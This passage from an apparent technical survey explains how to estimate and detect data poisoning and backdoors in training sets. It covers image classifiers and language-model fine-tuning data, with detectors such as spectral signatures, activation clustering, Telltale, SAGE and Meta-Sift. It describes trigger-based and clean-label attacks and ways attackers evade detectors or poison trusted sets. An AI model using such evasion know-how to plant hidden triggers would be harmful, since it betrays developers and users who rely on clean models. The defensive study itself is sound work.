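| Stop | 360 | 40 |
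| Speed limit | 12 | 588 |

52 labels are wrong, or 5.2%, with a 95% range of about 4.0% to 6.8%. Relabelling doesn't depend on irreducibility, because it checks each label rather than comparing populations. But it counts honest mistakes along with malicious changes, and the relabellers also make errors. If they mislabel 1% of the pictures, a clean dataset will appear to have about 1% wrong labels. Relabelling also doesn't detect clean-label poisoning.

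The rows of the table give the flip rates. Stop signs are mislabeled 10% of the time and speed-limit signs 2% of the time. This difference is worth investigating because it could come from an attacker who wants a car to ignore stop signs or from an annotator who labeled one folder carelessly. The defender can also use the flip rates to calculate the expected share of wrong labels for a different mix of signs. If 80% of the full dataset were stop signs, that share would be 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2% = 8.4%.

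The columns give different rates. Of the 628 pictures labelled "speed limit", 40 (6.4%) are really stop signs. Of the 372 labelled "stop", 12 (3.2%) are mislabelled. Someone who reports that "10% of the labels are flipped" should therefore say whether they mean 10% of the true stop signs or 10% of the pictures with a particular label.

Sometimes the trusted labels belong to pictures that are not in the suspect dataset. The defender can then train a classifier on the suspect labels, run it on the trusted pictures and, for each true sign, average the probabilities it gives to each label. If the probabilities are accurate, these averages approximate the flip rates. A classifier that is bad at recognising signs would make the suspect labels look worse than they are.

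Blanchard and colleagues showed how to estimate the rates without any trusted labels. They treat each labelled group as a mixture of the two true classes and solve two mixture problems. The first gives the largest share of the "speed limit" group that could consist of pictures like those in the "stop" group, and the second gives the reverse. With unlimited data, the results for the road signs would be 6.6% and 3.4%. These are slightly too high because each comparison group contains some wrong labels too. With *s* for the "stop" group's result and *t* for the other, the corrected share of wrong labels in the "stop" group is

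$$\frac{s\,(1-t)}{1-s\,t} = \frac{0.034 \times 0.934}{1 - 0.034 \times 0.066} \approx 3.2\%$$

and swapping *s* and *t* gives 6.4% for the "speed limit" group. The method needs the two error shares to add up to less than 100%. It also needs each class to be irreducible with respect to the other, for example because some stop signs look nothing like any speed-limit sign. If this second condition fails, the result is too high, because the method attributes as much of the overlap as possible to wrong labels. That is the opposite of the error in *e*<sub>min</sub>, where overlap makes the corrupted fraction look too small.

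Blanchard and colleagues assume that labels flip at random within each class, and a deliberate attack can easily break this assumption. Suppose an attacker relabels only the 100 stop signs in snow. The "speed limit" group then contains no stop signs in sunshine, so the ratio for sunny stop signs is zero, and the method's estimate of wrong labels in the whole group is also zero. Relabelling a random sample would still count the snowy signs correctly if the sample is large enough to include some.

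### Ordinary change over time

The calculations so far assume that the reference sample shows what clean data from the source looks like now. If the sample is a year old, the source may have changed without any tampering. Suppose the website from the earlier example now publishes 45% news, 33% forum posts and 22% reviews. The ratio for news is 0.9, so the ratio method gives an estimate that at least 10% of the dataset is corrupted. This is the same result as when the attacker inserted only reviews, even though every page here is genuine.

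Change over time can also hide an attack. If reviews had fallen to 12% of the clean pages and the other two types had grown in proportion, an attacker who filled 10% of the dataset with reviews would nearly restore the original mix. The suspect dataset would contain 49.5% news, 29.7% forum posts and 20.8% reviews, and the estimate would be only 1%.

Collecting more records doesn't help with either problem. Michel and Näf repeat a point by the statistician Jerome Friedman that two real samples almost never come from exactly the same distribution. With enough records, a powerful enough classifier will therefore tell them apart. A larger sample narrows the margin of error around the total difference, but it doesn't show how much of that difference is malicious.

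The defender can measure how much clean data normally changes by comparing two trusted samples from different dates using the same method. If samples taken a year apart give an estimate of 3%, a result of 4% for the suspect dataset is weak evidence of an attack. Subtracting the two to get 1% would be falsely precise, because the two differences may involve different kinds of records. Drawing the reference sample from the same websites and month as the suspect data also helps, although a sample that recent may not predate the tampering.

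The defender should also look at the records behind the estimate. The set with the lowest ratio shows which clean records have become rarer, but the attacker's records will be among those that have become more common. In the web-page example, a defender who finds a low ratio for news should therefore inspect the reviews.

### Deleted records

The ratio method fails when an attacker chooses which clean records to remove, because the contamination model doesn't cover that case. Suppose an attacker deletes the stop signs in snow, which make up 1% of the clean road-sign pictures, and changes nothing else. The ratio for that set is zero, so *e*<sub>min</sub> is 100%, although the true corrupted fraction is zero.

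The classifier limit works much better in this case. The best classifier labels every picture as suspect unless it shows a stop sign in snow. It correctly labels all the suspect pictures and 1% of the reference pictures, so 2*a* − 1 is 1%, which equals the lost share. Apart from sampling error, the limit also holds when an attacker chooses which records to replace, because replacing a share *e* of the records can't change the frequency of any kind of record by more than *e*.

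Calculating both figures is therefore worthwhile. If the ratio method gives 60% and the classifier limit is 1%, the most likely explanation is that some kind of record has almost disappeared. Either an attacker or ordinary data cleaning may have removed it. For example, if a developer starts discarding web pages with fewer than 50 words, the ratio for short pages falls to zero and the estimate jumps to 100%. Applying the same filter to the reference sample before the comparison prevents this false alarm.

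## Detecting altered samples without an original, and correcting the count

A defender who has neither an original nor a reference sample can search the suspect dataset for records that share an unusual pattern. Many detectors train a model on the suspect data and examine how it handles each record. The defender then has to correct the share of records flagged for false alarms and missed records. This correction is impossible when the detector flags a share that the user chose in advance.

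### Spectral signatures

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) introduced a detector that later methods build on. They tested it on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes of 5,000. They added a small coloured mark to pictures from one class, such as airplanes, and inserted them into another class, such as birds. With 250 or 500 of these pictures in the training data, the network classified most marked airplanes as birds.

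A neural network turns each picture, layer by layer, into lists of numbers called features. The detector uses the features from one of the last layers:

1. Train a network on the suspect dataset.
2. Take one class and collect the features *h* of every picture with that label.
3. Subtract the class average and find the direction *v* in which the features vary most.
4. Score each picture by how far it lies from the average in that direction, squared:

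$$\tau_i = \big((h_i - \bar h)\cdot v\big)^2$$

5. Remove the pictures with the highest scores. The number to remove is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned pictures that the user thinks possible.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for the other classes, then train a new network on what is left.

This works because the mark alone is enough to predict the label, so training amplifies its signal. The poisoned pictures end up far from the clean ones in the same direction. In the raw pixels, the signal was too weak for the method to detect.

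They also proved that the method separates the two groups if their average features are far enough apart:

$$\|\mu_{\text{clean}} - \mu_{\text{poisoned}}\| \ \ge\ \sigma\sqrt{6/e}$$

Here *e* is the corrupted share of the class and σ is an upper limit on the standard deviation of either group in any direction. At 5% the required distance is 11 standard deviations, and at 1% it is 24, although the method can succeed at shorter distances. Small groups are harder to find because they contribute less to the overall variation, so the main direction is less likely to point towards them.

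In most tests, no more than 10 poisoned pictures remained after the removal step. In the worst result, 57 out of 250 remained, for an attack that had originally worked only 74% of the time. The retrained networks misclassified marked pictures about as rarely as networks trained on clean data.

However, the number of removed pictures doesn't measure how many are corrupted, because it depends on how many the user expects. If the user expects 250 poisoned pictures, the method removes 375 from each of the ten classes, or 7.5% of the dataset, although only 0.5% is corrupted. It would remove just as many from a clean dataset. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), which uses the same kind of score as one component, instead flags records whose scores are well above average.

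*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) found that the original method failed when the target class held between 64 and 256 poisoned pictures alongside 5,000 clean ones. The method removed clean pictures instead, and the retrained network was more vulnerable than one with no defence. With 125 poisoned pictures, the attack already worked 63% of the time. Clean pictures of the same class also differ from each other, and the direction in which they differ most may have nothing to do with the attack.

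SPECTRE corrects for this natural variation before it looks for outliers:

1. Reduce the features from 4,096 numbers per picture to a much smaller set, because 5,000 pictures are too few to estimate how 4,096 features vary together.
2. Estimate the average and the spread of the clean pictures with a method that limits the influence of outliers.
3. Rescale the features so that clean pictures vary about equally in every direction. This is called whitening.
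4. Score each picture by its distance from the centre, giving more weight to directions in which the rescaled data still varies unusually strongly.
5. Remove 1.5 times the expected number of poisoned pictures from the class under attack, which a separate step has identified.

The user has to supply the corrupted share for both the estimate in step 2 and the removal in step 5. SPECTRE eliminated the simple one-pixel backdoor at every number of poisoned pictures tested. When the attacker split 250 poisoned pictures between two marks, 30 of them remained after removal.

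### Activation clustering

Another early detector splits each class into two groups. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a poisoned network uses different features to give the same label to a real speed-limit sign and to a stop sign with a sticker on it. They trained a network on the suspect data, collected the outputs of its last hidden layer, and reduced these to ten numbers per record. They then split each class using 2-means, an algorithm that assigns every record to the nearer of two centres.

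The algorithm always produces two groups, even when the class is clean, so the defender needs a rule for deciding whether one of them is poisoned. The researchers tested three:

- **Size.** Clean classes split somewhere between 50/50 and 70/30, while poisoned classes usually split more unevenly. The defender states the largest share an attacker could have corrupted and treats any smaller group as poisoned.
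- **Separation.** A standard measure called the silhouette score shows how distinct the two groups are. If it exceeds a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15, the defender treats the smaller group as poisoned, which assumes that the attacker corrupted less than half of the class. One poisoned class of traffic signs scored only 0.09, the same as its clean version.
- **Reclassification.** The defender trains a new network without the suspicious group and uses it to classify that group. If most of the records get a different label from the one they carry, they are probably poisoned. This rule doesn't require a guess about the corrupted share, but it requires another training run. It gave the most reliable results.

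The size of a poisoned group can serve as an estimate of how many samples were poisoned, unlike the number of pictures that spectral signatures removes. When researchers poisoned 15% of a class of digits, the smaller group held 15% of the class. In a set of film reviews, the method separated 479 of 5,277 negative reviews, which were the positive reviews that the researchers had mislabelled and signed with a trigger word.

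However, these attacks poisoned a large share of each class, roughly a tenth to a third, and on the traffic signs the researchers couldn't create a working backdoor with 10% or less. A mistake would also produce a large error, since treating the smaller part of a clean class as poisoned would give an estimate of 30% or more. Some newer filters for language-model training data also flag clean records. *GradSentry* (2026) compared several filters on entirely clean datasets, and two based on clustering flagged many records in some of them.

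### Following records through training

Telltale, which Gao, Peng and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025 in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, tracks how well the model fits each record over the course of training. A network goes through its training data many times, and each pass is called an epoch. Learning the backdoor is a separate task from learning to recognise ordinary pictures, so the loss on poisoned records fluctuates differently. Telltale detects this as follows:

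1. Train a model normally and note the loss on every record after each epoch.
2. Keep only the epochs after the model has largely stopped improving. On CIFAR-10, this was usually the last 25 to 34 of 120.
3. Compress each record's series of losses with a small neural network to reduce noise.
4. Apply a Fourier transform, which describes the series by how strong its fast and slow fluctuations are and how they line up in time.
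5. Group the records with DBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters and treats isolated records as outliers.

The transform is essential because the false positive rate rose to 40% without it. The clustering algorithm also matters, since 2-means flagged 51% of a clean dataset. DBSCAN doesn't require the number of clusters in advance, so the user doesn't have to guess the corrupted fraction.

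These are the main results on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Corrupted fraction | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 1% | 99.90% | 0.17% |
| Faint overlaid picture | 1% | 99.75% | 0.14% |
| Slight warping of the picture | 5% | 97.32% | 0.22% |
| Clean-label attack (Narcissus) | 0.05% | 96.00% | 0.61% |
| Attack designed to make poisoned features look clean | 0.3% | 95.33% | 1.97% |
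| None | 0% | – | 1.24% |

Telltale also worked on sound recordings, text and a model that estimates people's ages from photographs. Many of the records it missed may have been harmless. It failed to flag 67 of the warped pictures, but the trained model didn't assign the attacker's label to 40 of those.

Even these low error rates can produce a misleading count. In the Narcissus test, the attacker altered only 25 of the 50,000 pictures. Telltale caught 24 of them, but with a false positive rate of 0.61%, it also flagged about 305 clean pictures. The flagged share was around 0.66%, about 13 times the corrupted fraction of 0.05%.

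### Filtering by language models

Language models can examine the content of records without training a new model on the suspect data. The simplest filters measure perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a text, and flag the records with the highest scores. This would presumably catch the gibberish documents described earlier, but other poisoned text can be unusually predictable. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested such a filter on poisoned examples for three benchmark tasks, allowing it to flag at most 5% of the clean examples. It caught 2.8% of the poisoned examples in the first task and none in the other two. In all three, the poisoned examples had lower median perplexity than the clean ones. Flagging the lowest scores would have worked much better on two of the tasks, but a defender wouldn't know in advance whether to flag high or low perplexity.

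A more capable model can judge whether each record is suitable for training. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested a language-model judge and three anomaly detectors on 5,040 ordinary mathematics examples mixed with 100 poisoned ones. Most configurations caught none of the poisoned examples. The best, an anomaly detector applied only to the answers, missed most of them, even though the researchers had used the true 2% share to set its cut-off. The poisoned examples looked like ordinary mathematics questions and answers, so a judge had little to flag.

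A filter called VDC checks whether pictures match their captions, using a model that handles both images and text. In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) compared VDC with their own method of the same name on 19 attacks. On average, VDC caught 46.9% of the poisoned records and flagged 23.0% of the clean ones, while TraceGuard caught 98.4% and flagged 5.4%.

TraceGuard uses fixed, publicly available models to look for relationships between records. It checks whether similar pictures have similar captions, whether the same phrases keep recurring, and whether a caption fits its picture better once a phrase is deleted. It ranks the records by several of these measures and looks for those near the top of more than one ranking. The cut-off depends on where this agreement weakens, so the user doesn't specify a corrupted fraction. But TraceGuard also removed 5% to 10% of the records in clean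 datasets from a single source, and 20% of the records in a clean dataset that combined several sources.

Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, argue that filters based on content miss harmful records that look harmless. Their method compares how each record would change the model with how known unsafe answers would change it. They applied it to Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning set of 939,343 records, and removed the 20% that matched the unsafe answers most closely. Models trained on the rest resisted an automated attack on their safety training better than models whose data a language-model judge had filtered. As with spectral signatures, the 20% was a setting, not an estimate of how much of the data is harmful.

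A filter from September 2026 starts with the whole dataset. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to predict whether fine-tuning on a dataset would make a model misbehave in a particular way, such as by flattering users. Asked directly, leading language models did poorly. The researchers therefore split the task into steps:

1. A language model with search tools reads parts of a 1,000-record dataset and reports any harmful patterns and how common they are.
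2. Another model call rates how consistently the data encourages each kind of misbehaviour.
3. A simple statistical model combines the rating for the behaviour in question with the highest rating for any behaviour, how often that behaviour appeared after other training runs, and how often the target model already shows it.

Each method's score is the chance that it gave a higher forecast to a case in which misbehaviour increased than to one in which it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5, direct questions to the leading models scored between 0.48 and 0.65, and the three-step method scored 0.80.

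To turn this into a filter, the researchers gave the forecast and its reasoning to a language model that decided which records to drop. They repeated the process until no forecast exceeded the level for harmless data. On a test set where half the records were harmful, the forecasts helped the model find more of them.

They also filtered 1,000 records from UltraChat, an ordinary set of conversations. In multiple-choice tests of four models, the forecast-based filter did best or tied for best, but its advantage over deleting the same number of records at random was mixed. In simulated conversations with one of the models, the benefit was too small to distinguish from chance.

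This filter looks for records that could cause misbehaviour, whether or not anyone tampered with them, so the number it drops from UltraChat is not an estimate of the corrupted fraction. The test set also contained far more harmful records than a typical poisoned dataset would.

### From flagged records to a corrupted fraction

If a detector's error rates are known, the defender can correct the count. Let *q* be the flagged share of the dataset and *e* the corrupted fraction. The flagged records consist of the corrupted ones that the detector catches and the clean ones that it flags by mistake, so with TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates,

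$$q = e\cdot\text{TPR} + (1-e)\cdot\text{FPR}$$

and solving for *e* gives

$$e = \frac{q - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Suppose a detector flags 460 of 10,000 records, or 4.6%. It catches every corrupted record but also flags 3.6% of clean ones. The corrected estimate is

$$e = \frac{0.046 - 0.036}{1 - 0.036} \approx 1.0\%$$

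That is about 104 corrupted records. The other 356 flagged records are false alarms, so reporting 4.6% would overstate the corruption more than fourfold.

The number of false alarms varies by chance, which gives this estimate a 95% range of about 0.7% to 1.4%. Uncertainty about the false positive rate can matter more. If the 3.6% comes from a test in which the detector flagged 36 of 1,000 clean records, the true rate could plausibly be 2.6% to 4.9%. The corrected estimate would then range from 2.1% down to zero. Measuring the false positive rate to within 0.2 percentage points would take about 33,000 clean records. A defender without a reference sample would have to take that rate from tests on other data.

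The formula can't rescue detectors that remove a preset share, such as spectral signatures, because *q* then contains no information about *e*.

### When the error rates are too close

The denominator of the formula is the difference between the two error rates. As they approach each other, small mistakes have a growing effect on the estimate. The next table keeps the flagged share at 4.6% and shows the estimated corrupted fraction for different error rates:

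| True positive rate | If the false positive rate is 3.1% | If it is 3.6% | If it is 4.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 3.2% | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| 20% | 8.9% | 6.1% | 3.1% |
| 10% | 22% | 16% | 8.5% |
| 5% | 79% | 71% | 56% |

If the detector flags clean and corrupted records at the same rate, its flags don't help tell them apart, and the formula divides by zero.

Gao and colleagues tested CT, an older detector that also needs some trusted clean data, on the Narcissus attack. It flagged 12.00% of the poisoned pictures and 8.31% of the clean ones. Because these rates differ by only 3.7 percentage points, an error of 0.1 points in the flagged share would shift the estimated corrupted fraction by 2.7 points, far more than the true fraction of 0.05%.

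The perplexity filter did even worse on the task where it caught 2.8% of the poisoned examples. If it flagged 5% of clean examples, adding poison would reduce the flagged share. A defender who assumed that the filter worked would get an estimate below zero and probably conclude that the data was clean.

### Error rates from other datasets and attacks

A detector's false positive rate can differ between clean and poisoned datasets. Telltale flagged 1.24% of the clean CIFAR-10 dataset, but only 0.17% of the clean pictures when 1% of the dataset carried the patch trigger. In the poisoned dataset, it would have flagged about 1.17% of all pictures. Using the false positive rate from the clean dataset, the formula gives

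$$e = \frac{0.0117 - 0.0124}{0.999 - 0.0124} \approx -0.1\%$$

The defender would report no corruption, even though Telltale had found nearly all of the 500 poisoned pictures. Detectors that group a dataset's records are especially prone to this problem, because adding poisoned records can change how the clean ones are grouped.

True positive rates vary even more, because they depend on the attack. Li and colleagues' results for five of their 19 attacks show how much:

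| Attack | VDC, true positives | VDC, false positives | TraceGuard, true positives | TraceGuard, false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch Backdoor | 98.4% | 31.0% | 100% | 4.5% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | 74.7% | 65.5% | 100% | 5.3% |
| Shadowcast | 14.0% | 23.4% | 100% | 7.4% |
| BadMLLM | 11.6% | 7.8% | 99.5% | 16.2% |
| MP-Nav | 0% | 23.4% | 100% | 4.5% |

Suppose an attacker has corrupted 5% of a dataset, and the defender runs VDC and corrects the count with its average true-positive rate of 46.9% and false-positive rate of 23.0%. If the attack is Patch Backdoor, VDC flags 34.4% of the records and the corrected estimate is 48%. If it is Shadowcast, VDC flags 22.9% and the estimate is slightly below zero.

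TraceGuard's true positive rate seems far more stable, but it can depend on the corrupted fraction. When the researchers varied the size of one attack, TraceGuard missed the poisoned records at all four levels they tested between 0% and 5%. A rate measured at a high level of poisoning would overstate how well the detector works at a lower one. Attackers who know how a detector works can also design records to evade it.

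No test on known attacks can therefore establish the true positive rate for an unknown one. The defender can still calculate a minimum by setting the rate to 100%:

$$e \ \ge\ \frac{q - \text{FPR}}{1 - \text{FPR}}$$

If the true positive rate were lower, the detector would have missed some corrupted records and the real fraction would be higher. In the example with 460 flagged records, the defender can therefore report that at least 1.0% of the dataset is corrupted without knowing anything about the attack, provided that the 3.6% false positive rate is right for this dataset. The ratio method gives the same limit when applied to the unflagged records. These make up 95.4% of the suspect dataset but would make up 96.4% of a clean one, so at most 95.4/96.4, or 99.0%, of the dataset can be clean.

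Inspecting some of the records by hand avoids the need for published error rates. Suppose a reviewer checks 200 of the 460 flagged records, picked at random, and finds that 46 (23%) are corrupted. That implies about 106 corrupted records among those flagged, or 1.06% of the dataset. The reviewer also needs to check some unflagged records, because the detector may have missed part of the attack. If the reviewer checks 300 of these and all are clean, up to 1% of the unflagged records could still be corrupted at 95% confidence. The total could then be as high as about 2%, before allowing for sampling error in the 23% or for poisoned records that the reviewer failed to recognise.

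## Detectors that learn from a trusted set

A defender can use hand-checked records to correct a detector's count, and can also have a program compare every other record with them. The comparison gives a result for each record, whereas the estimates from a clean reference sample gave only a corrupted share for the whole dataset. How well this works depends on how large and varied the trusted set is and whether it is really clean.

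### Comparing every picture with 22 examples

*SAGE*, published in October 2026, needs very few examples. Its default set for CIFAR-10 holds 20 clean pictures, two from each class, and two pictures that an expert has confirmed as poisoned. All 22 come from the suspect dataset. A network trained on so few pictures would simply memorise them, so SAGE trains its network on a separate collection, CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes:

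1. Draw four groups of 200 pictures, with two pictures from each class in every group.
2. Use one group as references with known labels. Predict the labels of the other 600 pictures from the similarity between their features and those of the references.
3. Adjust the network so that pictures with the same label get similar features. Let each group take its turn as the references, then draw new groups.
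4. Freeze the network and replace the references with the 22 verified pictures. Their labels are now 1 for poisoned and 0 for clean.
5. Score every other picture in the suspect dataset, and remove those that score 0.5 or more.

The score is a weighted average of the verified labels *g*:

$$\hat g_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}}$$

Here *s* is the cosine similarity between the features of pictures *i* and *j*, and τ is a number learned in training that determines how much more the most similar examples count. Suppose τ is 13, close to the value in one of the study's tests, and a picture has a similarity of 0.8 to both verified poisons and 0.6 to all the clean examples. Each poison then counts about 13 times as much as a clean example, so the score is 0.57 and SAGE removes the picture. If the similarity to the poisons were 0.75, the score would be 0.41 and SAGE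 would keep the picture.

The researchers tested three clean-label attacks, each at three strengths, with 500 poisoned pictures among 50,000. In every test, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 on average, and it cut the attacks' success rates from between 15% and 100% to at most 5%. But it removed between 769 and 995 pictures, so it flagged 1.5% to 2.0% of the data when 1% was poisoned. SAGE did less well against four clean-label backdoors, whose success rates fell from at least 90% to between 13% and 46%.

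Without the two confirmed poisons, every *g* in the formula is zero, so every score is zero and SAGE removes nothing.

### Size and coverage

*SAGE* includes a test of how many references the network needs while it learns. The researchers varied the number and measured how accurately the similarity rule classified clean test pictures from CIFAR-100:

| References during training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
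| 22 | 51.7% |
| 100 | 63.9% |
| 200 | 73.5% |
| 500 | 68.7% |

Twenty-two references cover only about a fifth of the 100 classes, so most pictures had no reference with the right label. This drove τ to about zero, which means the network learned to ignore similarity. (The 51.7% must come from a test with more references, because a rule that averages 22 labels can predict at most 22 classes.) The table is therefore about training the network and doesn't give the number of verified pictures a defender needs.

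SAGE mistakenly removed about 180 to 220 clean pictures when its verified clean examples covered all ten classes evenly, but 1,500 to 2,200 when the researchers drew those examples at random. A random draw of 20 pictures misses one of the ten classes on average, so the pictures in that class have no verified example that resembles them. This may explain much of the difference.

Older methods need far more examples. In Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *De-Pois*, the defender trusts 20% of the training data, which is 10,000 pictures for CIFAR-10. The method trains a "mimic model" to imitate a model built only on clean data:

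1. One network invents new records to resemble the trusted ones, while a second tries to tell the two apart. A third checks whether each invented record fits its label. This continues until the enlarged set is as big as the original dataset.
2. Another pair of networks repeats the contest on the enlarged set. The half that tells real from invented records becomes the mimic model, and it usually gives clean records higher scores than poisoned ones.
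3. The cut-off is 1.96 standard deviations below the average score of the enlarged set. For CIFAR-10 that is −0.573 − 1.96 × 0.211 = −0.986. Anything lower counts as poisoned.

If the scores of clean records follow a bell curve, about 2.5% of them will fall below the cut-off by chance.

De-Pois's accuracy fell from about 90% to 70% on average when the trusted set shrank from 5% of the data to 0.5%. Several of the tests used equal numbers of clean and poisoned records, so random guessing would be about 50% accurate. Detection also got worse when the trusted set lacked some classes, because the method can't generate records of a class it has no examples of.

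Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, looked for poisoned pictures by tracking their loss during training. They added 250 guaranteed clean pictures to the training data and recorded the loss on every picture over 30 epochs. Their method, BaDLoss, measures how far each picture's series of losses lies from those of the 50 most similar clean examples. With seven attacks in CIFAR-10 at once, it cut the average attack success rate to 8%, compared with 64% for the other defences they tried. But it always discards 40% of the data, and only about 8% was poisoned, so at least four in five discarded pictures were clean.

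In theory, the trusted set doesn't have to grow with the dataset. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016) introduced a model in which the learner has a large untrusted dataset and a few verified records. *A Data Prism* (2017) applied it to crowd workers who each answer some of a long list of yes-or-no questions. The number of verified answers needed depends on the share of reliable workers and the accuracy wanted, but not on the length of the list. This result assumes that reliable workers are mostly right about randomly chosen questions. Untrusted data can't reduce the amount of trusted data needed without some assumption about the untrusted data.

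A large trusted set doesn't guarantee success either. In *Train in Vain* (2026), researchers hid poison in code that still worked, then trained a detector on 100,000 labelled examples, half clean and half poisoned. They found no useful cut-off, because any that caught more poison also flagged too much clean code.

### Poison in the trusted set

The experiments in *SAGE* don't test what happens when a poisoned picture is among the examples marked clean, but the formula suggests that even one could change the result. In the calculation above, suppose one of the 20 clean examples is actually poisoned and has a similarity of 0.8 to the poisoned picture under review. The score of the picture under review falls from 0.57 to 0.45, and that picture stays in the dataset.

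Chen and colleagues tested De-Pois with some poison in its trusted data. Its accuracy dropped by about 10% on average, changed little as the poisoned share rose to 20%, and fell quickly beyond that. De-Pois learns the overall pattern of the trusted data, which presumably makes it less sensitive to individual records.

Other defences are much more fragile. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, put poisoned records into the trusted sets of five well-known ones:

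| Defence and purpose | Poisoned records in trusted set | Result with clean set | Result with poisoned set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector, finds poisoned pictures | 1 of 100 | 99.95% caught | 3.1% caught |
| MNTD, finds backdoored models | 10 of 1,000 | score of 99.9 (guessing: 50) | score of 62.8 |
| Neural Cleanse, removes backdoors | 30 of 1,000 | attack succeeds 18.8% of the time | 62.7% |
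| I-BAU, removes backdoors | 8 of 1,000 | attack succeeds 12.6% of the time | 81.8% |
| MW-Net, trains despite wrong labels | 20 of 100 | 91.2% accuracy | 81.8% accuracy |

According to the study's summary, corrupting less than 1% of the trusted set is enough to do damage, but in this table only I-BAU's set had so little corruption. MW-Net was fairly robust, losing nine points of accuracy with a fifth of its trusted set mislabelled. The frequency detector's result is alarming because a single bad picture made it useless.

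### Programs and people as inspectors

A defender without a trusted source has to pick clean records out of the suspect dataset. Zeng and colleagues first tried five automated tools, including a version of spectral signatures, and had each select the 100 most normal-looking pictures per class. In one attack, a third of the target class was poisoned, and the best tool's selection from that class was 76% clean, compared with 67% for a random draw. Against a clean-label backdoor, one tool selected only poisoned pictures from the target class.

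They then hired 48 inspectors from three data-labelling companies. Each examined 1,000 small labelled pictures from CIFAR-10, 10% of them poisoned by one of 16 attacks. The inspectors missed 8% of the wrong labels and 11% of the pictures that had both a trigger and a wrong label. When the attack changed only the picture, they missed more than 86%, hardly better than guessing. They also rejected 9% of the clean pictures.

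These rates determine how clean a hand-checked set will be. If inspectors miss a share *m* of the poisoned records and wrongly reject a share *w* of the clean ones, the corrupted share of what they accept is

$$c = \frac{e\,m}{e\,m + (1-e)(1-w)}$$

For clean-label poisoning with *e* at 1%, this gives 0.95%, so the inspection achieves almost nothing. The chance that a trusted set of *n* accepted records contains no poison is then (1 − *c*)ⁿ:

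| Clean records needed | Used by | If 0.1% of the dataset is corrupted | If 1% is corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | SAGE | 98% | 83% |
| 100 | Frequency detector | 91% | 39% |
| 250 | BaDLoss | 79% | 9% |
| 1,000 | Neural Cleanse, I-BAU | 39% | under 0.1% |
| 10,000 | De-Pois | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

This is a good argument for small trusted sets. But SAGE also needs two confirmed poisons. If 1% of the pictures are corrupted and inspectors catch only 14% of those, they would have to look at about 1,400 random pictures to find two. They would also wrongly reject about 130 clean ones, and somebody would have to work out which two of the rejected pictures were poisoned. A forensic expert would presumably do better but take longer over each picture.

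The CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, and Zeng and colleagues left open whether people would do better with sharper ones. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) suggests they would not, at least when the trigger is well hidden. The researchers told 20 people what triggers usually look like and showed them groups of five pictures, each with one poisoned picture. The participants did no better than chance, even on the two higher-resolution datasets.

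### Sifting out a clean subset

Zeng and colleagues then built their own tool, Meta-Sift, on the idea that a model trained only on clean records should do badly on poisoned ones. It looks for the division of the dataset that makes a model trained on one part perform as badly as possible on the other. Each record *z* gets a weight *v* between 0 and 1 for how firmly it belongs to the training part:

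$$\max_v \sum_i (1-v_i)\,L\big(\theta^\star(v), z_i\big) \quad\text{where}\quad \theta^\star(v) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i v_i\,L(\theta, z_i)$$

The problem has two levels because each choice of weights requires training a new model, whose loss determines whether the weights were good. Solving this exactly would take too long. Meta-Sift instead goes through the data once, adjusting the model and the weights in turn, while a small extra network calculates each weight from the record's loss. It repeats this from several random starting points. Finally, it crops, rotates and blurs the pictures at random, averages each picture's weights and keeps the highest-weighted pictures in each class.

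On CIFAR-10, the 1,000 pictures Meta-Sift picked were all clean in each of 12 attack settings. I-BAU worked as well with such a set as with one known to be clean. But Meta-Sift could reliably pick out only about 5% of a dataset, and it assumes that poisoned records are a minority in every class. An attacker can break that assumption with few poisoned records if the class is rare. If a dataset of 50,000 pictures has 40 clean pictures of an unusual road sign, 41 poisoned ones would form a majority of that class but less than 0.1% of the dataset.

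*Secure Transfer Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found a more common weakness. It studied developers who take a ready-made image network and train only its last few layers, which takes much less computation than training all of it. Poisoned pictures are then hard to tell from clean ones. In one test on traffic signs, a quarter of the target class was poisoned, yet 16 of the 30 pictures that Meta-Sift chose from it were poisoned, about twice as many as a random draw would include. Even when given 1,000 pictures known to be clean, the CT detector mentioned earlier caught none of the poison in two attacks, and a newer detector called ASSET caught 32% and 23%.

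Their replacement accepts a picture only if it belongs to the largest cluster of its class in every layer examined. From those, it selects 1% of each class, favouring pictures whose nearest neighbours stay the same from layer to layer. These picks were entirely clean in 212 of 225 tests. The researchers then used them as seeds to find more clean pictures. At 10% of the dataset, the selection contained at most 7 poisoned pictures out of 7,325, or about 0.1%, well below the 0.8% that disabled I-BAU. However, this method also assumes that most of each class is clean.

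### Where trust can start

To trust a reference, the defender has to check it, which takes either an assumption about the poison or another reference that also needs checking. Using an outside model means trusting the data that model learned from. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025), for example, separates clean from suspicious pictures using CLIP, which learned from 400 million pictures and captions from the internet.

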